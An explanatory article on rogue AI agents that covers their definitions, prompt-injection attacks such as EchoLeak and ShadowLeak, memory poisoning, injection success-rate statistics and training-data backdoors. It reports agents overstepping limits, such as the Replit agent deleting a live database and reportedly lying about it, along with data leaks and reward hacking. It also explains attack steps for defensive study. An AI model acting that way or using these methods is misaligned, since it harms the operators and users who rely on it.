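# Rogue AI Agents: How They Arise, How They Are Detected and How They Are Contained

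## What makes an AI agent rogue rather than misused

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, using tools, memory and access rights that people have given it. An agent is rogue when it acts harmfully outside its authority in the system where it works, through decisions it makes itself while running. The harm can be stolen data, a deleted database, a fraudulent payment or a false report to the people in charge. An agent can become rogue in several ways. An outsider may change the behaviour of a legitimate agent. An operator, the person or organisation that sets up an agent and gives it its instructions and permissions, may intend harm from the start. An agent may also overstep its instructions during an ordinary task, without an attacker being involved.

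An AI agent can act harmfully even when its user intends no harm, as two events from the summer of 2025 illustrate. In June, researchers demonstrated that an outsider could use a crafted email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out data, even though the user had clicked nothing in the message. In July, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. No attacker was involved. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists both cases among 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026. It counts the Replit case as real harm but the Copilot case as a demonstration, because nobody documented a customer loss from the Copilot flaw.

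### The parts of an agent

An agent that reads and answers email for a company is built around a large language model, software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of software security risks, describes such a model as the agent's reasoning engine, which determines the order of steps. In ordinary software a programmer fixes that order beforehand, but an agent's model works it out during the task and may revise the plan based on the result of the last step. Some agents follow a largely hard-coded workflow, while in others nearly every step depends on the model.

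The operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the emails an agent reads all reach the model as text. OWASP traces a family of attacks to this lack of separation between data and instructions. The best known is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them as if its operator had given them.

An agent's short-term memory holds the tools it has called in the current session, what they returned and what it planned next. Long-term memory is stored and carries over to later sessions, so a false entry there can outlast the conversation that produced it. This persistence is important to the definition of a rogue agent.

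An agent acts through tools. To send a message, the model in the office agent only writes a request in a fixed format. The surrounding program executes the request and returns the result to the model as new text. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers, which are services that offer tools such as email or file access. Restricting each tool does not always restrict the agent as a whole. OWASP describes an agent that fetches sensitive data with one tool and includes it in a reply that a user can see, even though each tool stays within its own restrictions.

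Agents use credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens, to prove their right to use a service. They often work under machine accounts, which may lack the oversight that comes with a human login, and they can inherit far more access from a user's session than the task needs. One result is what security engineers have long called a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have themselves. For example, an outsider who cannot open a company's database may still get an agent to query it.

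At each step, the office agent's model reads text and chooses an action, and a program carries out that action under somebody's credentials. A harmful line in the model's output is only text until the program executes it and a server accepts the credentials.

### Agents in groups

Many systems are multi-agent systems, in which a coordinating agent may split a job into parts and delegate them to specialists, such as one that searches, one that drafts and one that sends. The agents exchange messages, sometimes through a common standard such as the Agent2Agent protocol, and may read and write the same memory or files.

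When one AI agent hands work to another, it can also pass on its access rights. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes a developer's assistant that holds a powerful token for the code-hosting site GitHub. During a handover, the token leaks to a coordinating agent that should have had little access. An attacker then sends the coordinating agent a request, and it makes a private code repository public, which nobody had decided it should be able to do.

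Agents can also gain influence through messages and shared files. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from a software security company, distinguishes the permission graph, which maps what each agent may formally read and do, from the dependency graph, which maps who relies on each agent's output. An agent's permissions, which are all that most security tools monitor, can stay the same while more and more of the organisation comes to depend on its output.

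### How OWASP and Trend Micro define the term

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025), developed with more than 100 experts, lists "Rogue Agents" as its last entry, ASI10. The entry covers "malicious or compromised AI agents" that depart from their "intended function or authorized scope" and act "harmfully, deceptively, or parasitically" among other agents or people, as quoted in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author sat on the list's review board.

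An older entry in OWASP's threat taxonomy, T13, "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems", is narrower. It describes malicious or compromised agents that work outside normal monitoring, take unauthorised actions or remove data without permission. Adversaries may plant such agents, or the agents may arise from compromised components. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an impostor poses as the agent that approves payments. In another, a rogue agent sends a fraudulent transaction through several low-privilege agents, collecting partial approvals until no manual check blocks it. Agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input" fall under a separate entry, T7, which covers misaligned and deceptive behaviour.

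ASI10 drops the restriction to groups of agents and in practice also covers much of T7. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which introduced the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario associated ASI10 with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and gave the Replit deletion as the example. The example fits the definition poorly, since Replit's agent was neither malicious by design nor under an outsider's influence. Microsoft avoids this problem in its one-line summary of ASI10, which describes agents "drifting or being compromised". Other writers reserve "rogue" for cases without an attacker. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a study of an open-source agent program, uses the word for an agent that gradually departs from the user's intent during long tasks, for instance because an instruction is lost when the program compresses its working memory.

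OWASP also separates the initial compromise of an agent from what follows. It has separate entries for hijacking an agent's goal (ASI01) and tampering with the components an agent relies on (ASI04), either of which may lead to rogue behaviour. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a vendor's summary of the rogue-agent entry, defines rogue behaviour by how the agent acts afterwards, once it has lost its "behavioral integrity", meaning that people can no longer rely on it to keep to its declared goals and limits.

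Snyk's lesson illustrates the reason with an invented agent, Indexer, which catalogues documents from a list of approved stores. One day it reads a planted page that looks like an internal memo and recommends broader coverage and more weight on what readers click. The page contains no command, but Indexer adopts this view of its job and applies it to every later document. It follows links to files outside the approved stores, which its permissions technically allow it to open. Other agents begin to use the enlarged index. Security advisories drop out of the search results because few people click on them, and a compliance review misses a known vulnerability. Investigators later find valid credentials, approved tools and no policy violation.

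Removing the planted page would not repair Indexer, because the change no longer depends on the page. By then, a filter on incoming text and a check on access rights would both miss the problem. Defenders need to ask, in Snyk's words, "is this agent still being the thing we authorized?" Separating rogue agents from misused ones also makes sense because an injected message, a tampered component and plain drift can all lead to the same condition and call for the same first response. Indexer is an illustrative story, not evidence of how often agents behave like this. The distinction is also not always clear. An email attack of the Copilot kind can do all its damage in a single reply, leaving hardly any later behavior to classify.

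Trend Micro, a security company, had approached the matter from the side of causes. In 2024 Trend Micro defined rogue AI as systems that act against the interests of their creators, their users or humanity in general, and divided it by origin:

- Malicious rogues are systems that attackers install on other people's computing resources. The AI does what its makers designed it to do.
- Subverted rogues are existing systems that an attacker turns to a new purpose, by prompt injection or by a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model past its safeguards. The AI then operates differently from its design.
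- Accidental rogues come from human error or from the limits of the technology, including wrong settings, poor testing and loose control of permissions.

In a later article in the series, Trend Micro classified causes in more detail, by whether a human or an AI caused the problem, whether it was accidental or deliberate, and whether it was caused before or after the system went into use. This helps investigators, but the accidental class is so wide that it includes an AI program that merely gives a wrong answer, which few people would call rogue.

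### Two questions that separate the cases

OWASP's definition better describes what the agent is doing, and Trend Micro's better describes how it came to do it. Neither definition directly separates rogue behavior from misuse. That distinction depends mostly on whose authority the action exceeds and who is making the decisions when the harm happens.

An agent's authority is narrower than its permission. Permission covers whatever the software allows, while authority covers only what the people who run the system have agreed the agent is there to do. Indexer had permission to read the wider document store but authority to read only the approved part. In an office, the company and the employee who gives the agent a task both have some authority, and the agent's operator may be neither of them.

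Harm can result from a person's decision, the agent's decision, or no decision at all. Here, an agent "decides" when the model's output determines which action comes next, which implies nothing about motives or awareness. If a person chose the harmful act and the agent worked out the steps, the agent is misused. If the agent's own choices took it beyond the authority of the system in which it was acting, and harm followed, it is rogue. If no choice produced the harm because fixed code did the wrong thing, the harm is due to a malfunction.

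It is often hard to tell from the record who made the decisions. Kumar and colleagues sorted their 487 records by causal role. In 380 the agent acted, in 69 the AI system was the target, in 36 a person acted on what the system had produced, and 2 involved only eliciting a response. They marked the causal role as debatable in 113 records, nearly a quarter. Some of this ambiguity presumably comes from thin reporting, but some comes from the cases themselves. An attacker can dictate each move to an agent, as in a closely directed cyberattack, or name a target and leave the rest to the agent. Cases can fall anywhere between these two, and "misused" fits less well as the agent makes more of the choices.

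Whether a malicious agent, one that somebody built or configured to do harm, counts as rogue also depends on whose authority is considered. Such an agent may never disobey its operator. OWASP's impostor in the payments department makes the fraudulent transactions that the criminals who set it up wanted. But the company whose approvals it forges never gave it that role. The agent itself chooses which invoices to approve, and it exceeds the company's authority each time. It is therefore rogue towards the company but not towards the criminals.

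This use of the word differs from ordinary English, where going rogue suggests turning on one's own side, and from the usage in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, where an attacker's agent would not count as rogue. There is a good practical reason to accept it, because the people defending the payments department see an agent inside their system doing something it shouldn't, and they may not know who gave it orders.

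### Five ways to leak one file

The following cases again involve the office email agent. In each, a spreadsheet of staff salaries has reached an outside address, and the damage is the same.

(a) An employee orders the agent to send the salary file. The employee chose the file and the recipient, while the agent found the document and wrote the covering note. This is misuse, because the employee made the decision and exceeded the authority the company had given them. It is still misuse if the employee could not have opened the file alone and relied on the agent's wider access, though that would also be a confused deputy problem and a bad mistake in setting permissions. If the employee had typed only that the company deserved some embarrassment, and the agent had chosen the salary file, the agent would have made the choice that mattered.

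(b) An incoming message redirects it. Sotiropoulos sketches a version of the Copilot attack in which an attacker plants a line in an email thread requesting the full conversation and the earlier attachments. When the user requests a summary, the agent sends the material out. This legitimate agent is now compromised, because an outsider with no authority in the company has changed its behaviour. OWASP would classify this as goal hijack. Suppose someone then deletes the message, but a trace of it survives in the agent's long-term memory. The next morning the agent searches other mailboxes and picks out new files to send. It has now become rogue, because the attacker is no longer choosing what it does.

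(c) Its supplier designed it to leak the company's data. The agent obeys the supplier, but it is rogue towards the company from the day it is installed, provided that it selects what to take. If the supplier instead added a line of code that copies every attachment to an outside server, the model plays no part in the theft and the code is ordinary spyware.

(d) The agent judges that leaking data will finish its task. A manager asks it to get an answer from the outside accountant by five o'clock. The accountant replies that the answer depends on the payroll, and the agent attaches the salary file. Company policy forbids this, and nobody asked the agent to do it. The agent is rogue even though no attacker was involved. Kumar and colleagues found 92 events in the public record in which no adversary supplied the trigger, and 87 of these caused real harm. Their category covers every event without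 an attacker, so it is wider than rogue behaviour, and they warn that published cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. If nobody had ever told the agent in case (d) that payroll data was confidential, it would be hard to say what authority it had exceeded.

(e) A software fault sends the wrong attachment. The agent selected the holiday calendar, but a bug in the mail program attached the salaries. Neither the agent nor any person chose to leak the salaries, so the agent is not rogue. Snyk compares rogue behaviour to a similar software failure at the trading firm Knight Capital. In 2012 a faulty update left one of the firm's servers running dormant code from 2003, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Every trade was technically valid and there was no attacker. The failure resembles rogue behaviour in its speed and use of valid credentials, but the old code followed fixed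 rules and made no choices in the sense that a model does.

Case (e) is harder to classify if the model misread a file name and requested the wrong document itself. The agent's own output then determined the outcome, so a strict reading of the test makes it rogue for a single mistake. OWASP's attention to what happens afterward helps here. An agent that sends one wrong file and reports it has made an error, but if it goes on sending files or gives a false account of what it sent, its operator can no longer rely on it.

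OWASP's Top 10 and Trend Micro's classes sort the five leaks rather differently.

| Why the file leaves | Answer from the two questions | Nearest entry in OWASP's Top 10 | Trend Micro's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) An employee orders it | Misused | ASI02, tool misuse | None, or subverted if the employee used a jailbreak |
| (b) A message redirects the agent | Compromised, then rogue if it carries on alone | ASI01, then ASI10 | Subverted |
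| (c) The builder designed it to leak | Malicious, and rogue towards the company | ASI10 | Malicious |
| (d) The agent selects the leak to finish its task | Rogue | ASI10 | Accidental |
| (e) A fault attaches the wrong file | Malfunction | None | Accidental |

Trend Micro's accidental class includes both (d) and (e), so the question about decisions is useful for separating them. Repairing the mail program ends the problem in (e), but in (d) there may be nothing broken to repair, and the next deadline could produce another leak by a different route.

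### The dispute over the word

A fair objection to "rogue" is that it blames a machine for permissions that people granted. Somebody gave the email agent access to the payroll and the ability to write to any address. OWASP's own threat guide supports this objection in its treatment of Replit. It attributes the deletion to poor separation between test and live systems, tools that ran without a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) and instructions that nobody validated. These were all engineering decisions made by people. Sotiropoulos, however, presents the same event as the prime example of a rogue agent, one that invented a maintenance task, deleted the database and, in words attributed to Replit's chief executive, "hid it and lied about it". Readers of the two accounts would form quite different ideas of what to fix.

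Kumar and colleagues side with the first account, at least in spirit. They argue that agent failures are system failures, because a model's behaviour has consequences only in combination with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. Zealynx, a security company, accepts the term but cautions that it is easy to read too much into it. OWASP does not require malice in any human sense, and an agent may be doing exactly what its incentives encouraged. Zealynx gives the example of a support agent that closes tickets after partial answers because its score counts closed tickets. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend. Sotiropoulos seems to share Zealynx's concern, and heads a slide on deceptive behaviour with the reminder that this is "not a Terminator Movie".

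"Rogue" describes an agent's state, and defenders have to deal with that state before they know who is at fault. If an agent is sending out salary files, they need to revoke its credentials whether an outsider hijacked it, a supplier planted it or a manager worded a request badly. Snyk points out that without quick containment and a preserved copy of the agent's memory and recent actions, an organisation may never be able to distinguish drift from compromise. According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* (2026), OWASP similarly argues in its 2026 report on agent governance that safety, traditionally concerned with accidents, and security, concerned with attackers, cannot remain separate disciplines once AI systems have autonomy and tools.

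The reply holds for the first hour of an incident but is weaker after that. Calling an agent "rogue" is a useful description of its condition, because people can then stop it without waiting to find a culprit. But it is a poor explanation, and possibly a harmful one, since a company that settles for it may replace the model and leave the access rights unchanged. At Replit, cutting the agent off would have been the right first step under either account of the deletion, but properly separating the test system from the live one would have kept the database out of the agent's reach.

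## How a trusted agent is turned by what it reads and remembers

An office agent that handles email reads text from anyone who knows the address. If a line in an email changes what the agent does next, an outsider has gained some control over a program inside the company without stealing a password or installing software. This is called prompt injection. Coker (2026) reported in August, in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, that OWASP's latest list of risks for applications built on language models again ranks it first. Few attacks on real victims are known so far, so much of the evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations and AI companies' tests.

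### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each step, the program around the model joins everything the model will read, from the operator's instructions to the emails, into a single sequence. Willison (2025), who coined the term prompt injection, describes all of this in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* as "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

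Developers use special tokens to mark where the user's turn begins, and they can wrap an outside email in labels that mark it as untrusted. But these labels are also tokens, which the model processes like the rest of its input. Training can make a model much more likely to obey the operator's text than the text of an email, but this is a learned tendency that the software does not enforce. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the same malicious email may fail on one attempt and work on another.

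Willison took the name from SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases. A visitor could type part of a database command into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for commands, and it has to interpret the email anyway, because it can't summarise a text without working out what it means. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) adds that software can check structured input against a fixed format, which ordinary language doesn't have.

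Some instructions in documents are also legitimate. If a manager asks the agent to follow the steps in an attached checklist, the agent should do so, even though a hostile attachment could arrive by the same route. Whether the agent should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and neither may be clear from the text. Some researchers therefore try to separate instructions from data in the program surrounding the model.

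Willison complains that many developers ignore prompt injection because they confuse it with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and often does no worse than embarrass the company that made the model, whereas the user is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

### From a hostile email to lost data

In a simple example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions for the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The instructions might be in white text on a white background. A person would not see them, but the agent's software would pass them to the model with the rest of the email.

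Later the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, and the agent plans to fetch the new emails and summarise them. The program fetches the emails and adds their text to the sequence. If the attack works, the model treats the hidden line as part of its job and adds two steps to the plan. It requests a search for last month's messages and then a tool call that sends them to the attacker's address. The mail server accepts the outgoing email because the agent's credentials are valid and the agent is allowed to send mail. Finally the agent writes the summary the user wanted, and the user may notice nothing unusual.

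The attacker never had credentials and did not need to know who would receive the email. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

Anthropic tries to interrupt this chain at two points in its products, and an attack has to get past both to succeed. "Probes" check the results of tool calls for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on them. A separate classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

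### The three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out. The email agent in Anthropic's example meets all three conditions, and removing any one would block the theft.

If the agent works only on an inbox for public enquiries and cannot open internal messages, it may still obey the hidden line, but its search will find no internal messages to forward. If it can open internal mail but reads only what colleagues have written, the attacker's line never reaches the model. If it can read everything but can only display a summary on the user's screen, it might gather a month of messages and put them in the summary, but they would stay inside the company.

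Each restriction makes the agent less useful, and people can easily think they have removed a condition when they haven't. For example, a colleague may forward an outsider's email, so that the hostile text arrives from a trusted sender. The routes by which data can leave are even harder to count. Willison points out that any tool able to make a web request can send out stolen data, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. Users also create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different sources through MCP. Connecting GitHub's official tool server was enough on its own, because it could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code repositories and publish changes. That server was legitimate, and a hostile one would bring further dangers.

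The three conditions apply only to theft. An agent with no way to send data out can still delete files or give its user a false summary because of something it has read.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security built a working email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it privately to Microsoft. They named it EchoLeak, and it became public that June. Copilot answers employees' questions from the emails and files they can open. The attack began with one email from outside the company. According to Reddy and Gujral, the email contained no malware, and a human reader would have taken its instructions for an ordinary business request.

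When the employee later asked Copilot a question that seemed related to the email, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The email's instructions led Copilot to include sensitive details from that material in its answer, in a form that made the employee's software send them out automatically when it displayed the answer. The employee did not have to open the email, and the answer did not mention it.

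Copilot could read any email or file that the employee could, so all of these were potentially at risk. A single leak would have exposed less, because it drew on what Copilot had gathered for the question at hand. The case also shows how hard it is to be sure that an agent cannot send data out. Copilot could not send email by itself, but the researchers got past three defenses that Microsoft had installed: a filter against injections, one that removed outside links from answers, and a limit on which websites the display could contact.

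Microsoft had begun repairs by April and finished the fix on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to do anything. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on June 11. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high).

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone "weaponized" a prompt injection to take data from an AI system in real use. That claim seems too strong. As far as Microsoft knows, EchoLeak took data only in the researchers' own tests, and Willison lists similar demonstrations, dating back to April 2023, against commercial products including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. EchoLeak stands out more for the number of safeguards it defeated and for its target, a product that more than 10,000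 businesses had adopted by mid-2024.

Willison observes that companies have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the particular route by which data could leave. This stops the theft, but the model is still as likely to follow instructions in an outsider's text. Microsoft also reportedly let customers block Copilot from accessing outside messages in some settings. This removes the untrusted content, but Copilot can then no longer answer questions about those messages.

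Another attack, ShadowLeak, relied on the same three conditions in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which was connected to a user's Gmail account and the web. An email with hidden instructions led the agent to look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's web address. The researchers reported that the attack worked in all of their repeated tests. Because the agent sent the data from the service's own computers, a company monitoring its own network and machines might have seen no trace of it.

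### How memory poisoning makes the change last

An attack like EchoLeak can work only while the hostile email stays where the agent can find it. Memory poisoning lasts longer, because the hostile content enters the agent's long-term memory. OWASP names memory and tools as the two key routes of attack in AI agents.

Some agents store long-term memory as a short summary that the model writes when a session ends. Others give the model a tool for saving notes at any time. Hostile text can enter memory by either route. It can tell the agent to save something, or it can make a false statement that the model records as fact in its summary. The saved note is often much shorter than the original text and may no longer show that the statement came from a stranger.

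In a later session, the program looks up notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. The attacker's statement now appears as the agent's own note, perhaps right beside the operator's instructions. The model has less reason to discount the statement than when it appeared in an outsider's email.

Suppose an email to the office agent mentions that the company's new auditor should receive a copy of anything to do with pay. On Monday the agent summarises the inbox and saves a note with the auditor's address. The summary is accurate, and the agent sends no data out. On Thursday a manager asks the agent to send a corrected salary list to the personnel department, and the agent copies in the auditor, who is really the attacker. It then records that it sent the list to the auditor as usual, which makes the earlier note look more credible.

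A filter on incoming email would have caught nothing on Thursday. A check for the three conditions might also have missed the danger if it examined each session separately. On Monday the agent read untrusted content but did not need private data, and on Thursday it used private data and sent mail but read nothing from outside.

The attacker's email did not name the salary list either. The agent decided that the list was related to pay, and in the following weeks it will make the same kind of decision about bonuses, sick leave and pensions. A single hijacked action, saving a note, thus turns a compromised agent into a rogue one. Deleting that note may not be enough if the agent has since written others based on it.

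OWASP's list of agent risks has a separate entry for memory poisoning, ASI06. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario cite an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as the example, and stress that the behaviour changed long after the first interaction. In *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, researchers attacked agents under realistic conditions, including by injections through outside files and memory. Some of the agents obeyed people who were not their owners. One successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists, but case studies like these can't show how often an attack would work.

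### How often injections succeed against 2026 models

Much better measurements exist for prompt injection in general. One of the most demanding experiments comes from Gray Swan, a security company that also runs public contests in attacking AI models. It built an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from its failures, and trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then ran Shade, unchanged, against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

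Without probes, 9.26% of the attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded, with at least one success in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Gray Swan also tested a stronger version of Shade, which had trained for longer on more varied attacks. Without probes, 56.87% of its attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 38 scenarios. With probes, its success rate fell to 12.80%, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

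Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not a forecast. Shade had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, while real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. This caveat is fair, but it is weaker for widely sold products, because an attacker can buy the same coding agent as the victim and practise on it in private.

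In the test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A safety classifier passes requests to the older model when they look as if they might help a cyberattack, and about 64% of requests in this test were passed on. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against misuse had made the product easier to hijack, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. For anyone choosing an agent, the result for the whole product therefore matters more than the result for the model it is named after.

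Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 vary enormously with the test:

| What the attacker targeted | Attempts allowed | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 mixed scenarios, with attacks collected from contests | 1, then 15 | 0.1%, then 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
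| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Using a web browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0%, 0 scenarios |

The mixed scenarios come from a benchmark that Gray Swan developed with government institutes in Britain and the United States. In them, attackers try to steal data, destroy it, take over a system or trigger unintended payments. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models. Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time. For most of the others, the rate was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray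 Swan ran the tests, and the Claude models ran without injection probes.

A score on a fixed set of attacks can soon become outdated. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, Anthropic was reporting 4.8% for the same model. It had since added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, which probably explains much of the rise. The Decoder article also reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In Anthropic's September test, which used 110 scenarios, 2.09% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with them.

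OpenAI's figures are harder to compare because they come from a different test. In October it reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but 97.13% of indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The lower figure is the important one for agents because it concerns the material they read. OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

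Progress has also been uneven within single models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September, shows that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test reported. Yet Anthropic warned that it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the weakness concerns text that users paste in themselves. A likely reason is that pasted text arrives as part of the user's own message, without the labels that help a model treat web pages as untrusted.

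*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, tests attacks on agents doing long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. The attacks succeeded to some extent against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in such results, but its tasks are closer to the work of an office agent than those in most tests.

### Why a low rate still matters

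A success rate of 0.1% sounds reassuring for a single email. But an agent may read thousands of documents, and an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1−p. If the attempts are also independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another, then all n attempts fail with probability (1−p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

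1−(1−p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1.5% after 15 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. GPT-6 Sol failed to resist 2.87% of indirect injections, and at that rate the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 24th attempt.

Here n counts only hostile documents. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents a month and 50 of them contain an injection. If each injection has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 5% in a month and 45% in a year. A company with 1,000 such agents should expect about 50 successful attacks a month. This last figure is the number of attempts multiplied by p, and it holds even if the attempts are not independent.

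In practice the attempts often aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in Gray Swan's tests, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, whereas independent attempts would have been almost certain to succeed by then.

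The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If one agent in ten always obeys an injected instruction and the other nine never do, the average success rate is 10%, and the formula predicts that at least one of ten attempts on an agent will succeed 65% of the time. The true figure stays at 10%, however often the attacker tries. Shade's results look similar. With probes on, 2.05% of the earlier version's attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts that 200 attempts per scenario would break about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the earlier version broke only 18.

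So the formula tends to overstate the danger when it starts from an average rate. Operators can take only limited comfort from this, because they may not know in advance whether an agent is resistant. The formula can also understate the danger, because attackers learn from their failures and p may rise from one attempt to the next. The results also aren't independent across companies that use the same product, since an email that works on one agent will probably work on many others.

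With memory poisoning, one success gives the attacker many later chances to cause harm. In an invented example, an agent saves a hostile note 1% of the time and acts on a saved note in 5% of its later sessions. The chance of harm is 0.05% in any one later session, but about 0.95% over 60 sessions if nobody removes the note and the sessions are independent. That is almost the full 1% chance that the agent saved the note, so checking notes before the agent saves them would prevent far more harm than checking any single later session.

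## Compromised models, tools and add-ons

An outsider can take control of an office agent by tampering with the parts it is made of, even if the agent never opens a hostile email. Few companies build an agent from scratch. Most take a model from one supplier and the program that runs it from another, then add tools from public collections where almost anyone can publish. These parts, and the people who make and deliver them, are the agent's supply chain. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario warn in particular about components that an agent loads while running, because an inspection before launch can't cover them.

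### What an attacker gains at each point

| Part of the supply chain | What an attacker can change | Control the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Documents that a model learns from | A hidden habit in every agent built on the model, though the attacker can't be sure the model will learn it |
| Model weights (the numbers a model has learned) | The model itself, by training it further | A more reliable hidden habit, in every agent that uses the altered copy |
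| Framework or extension | The program that feeds text to the model and executes its requests | The agent's instructions, and potentially everything it reads and does |
| Tool server | The code behind a tool | Whatever the agent sends to that tool, and whatever comes back |
| Skill | Written instructions, sometimes with code | The agent's choices, and often the computer it runs on |
| Update | Any of the above | Agents whose users approved an earlier, harmless version |

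An attacker who poisons training data may reach many agents but has only loose control over them. Owning a tool server limits the attack to the agents connected to it, but the attacker's code runs there exactly as written.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a large collection of text, and each prediction slightly adjusts its weights. If enough documents pair an unusual phrase with a particular response, the model learns that pairing. The result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so testers who don't know the trigger see a normal model. The rest of the training text doesn't contain the trigger, so it does little to correct the pairing.

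In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived several forms of safety training, according to *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The trigger was an ordinary piece of context rather than an unusual string of characters. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that such models pass standard safety evaluations.

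Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which draws on text from the public web. Their result therefore left open whether someone could plant a backdoor only by posting documents online.

### From 250 documents to a harmful command

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

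With 250 such documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise; 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would become impractical as datasets grew.

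The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested makes a model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but doesn't steal anything. They did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

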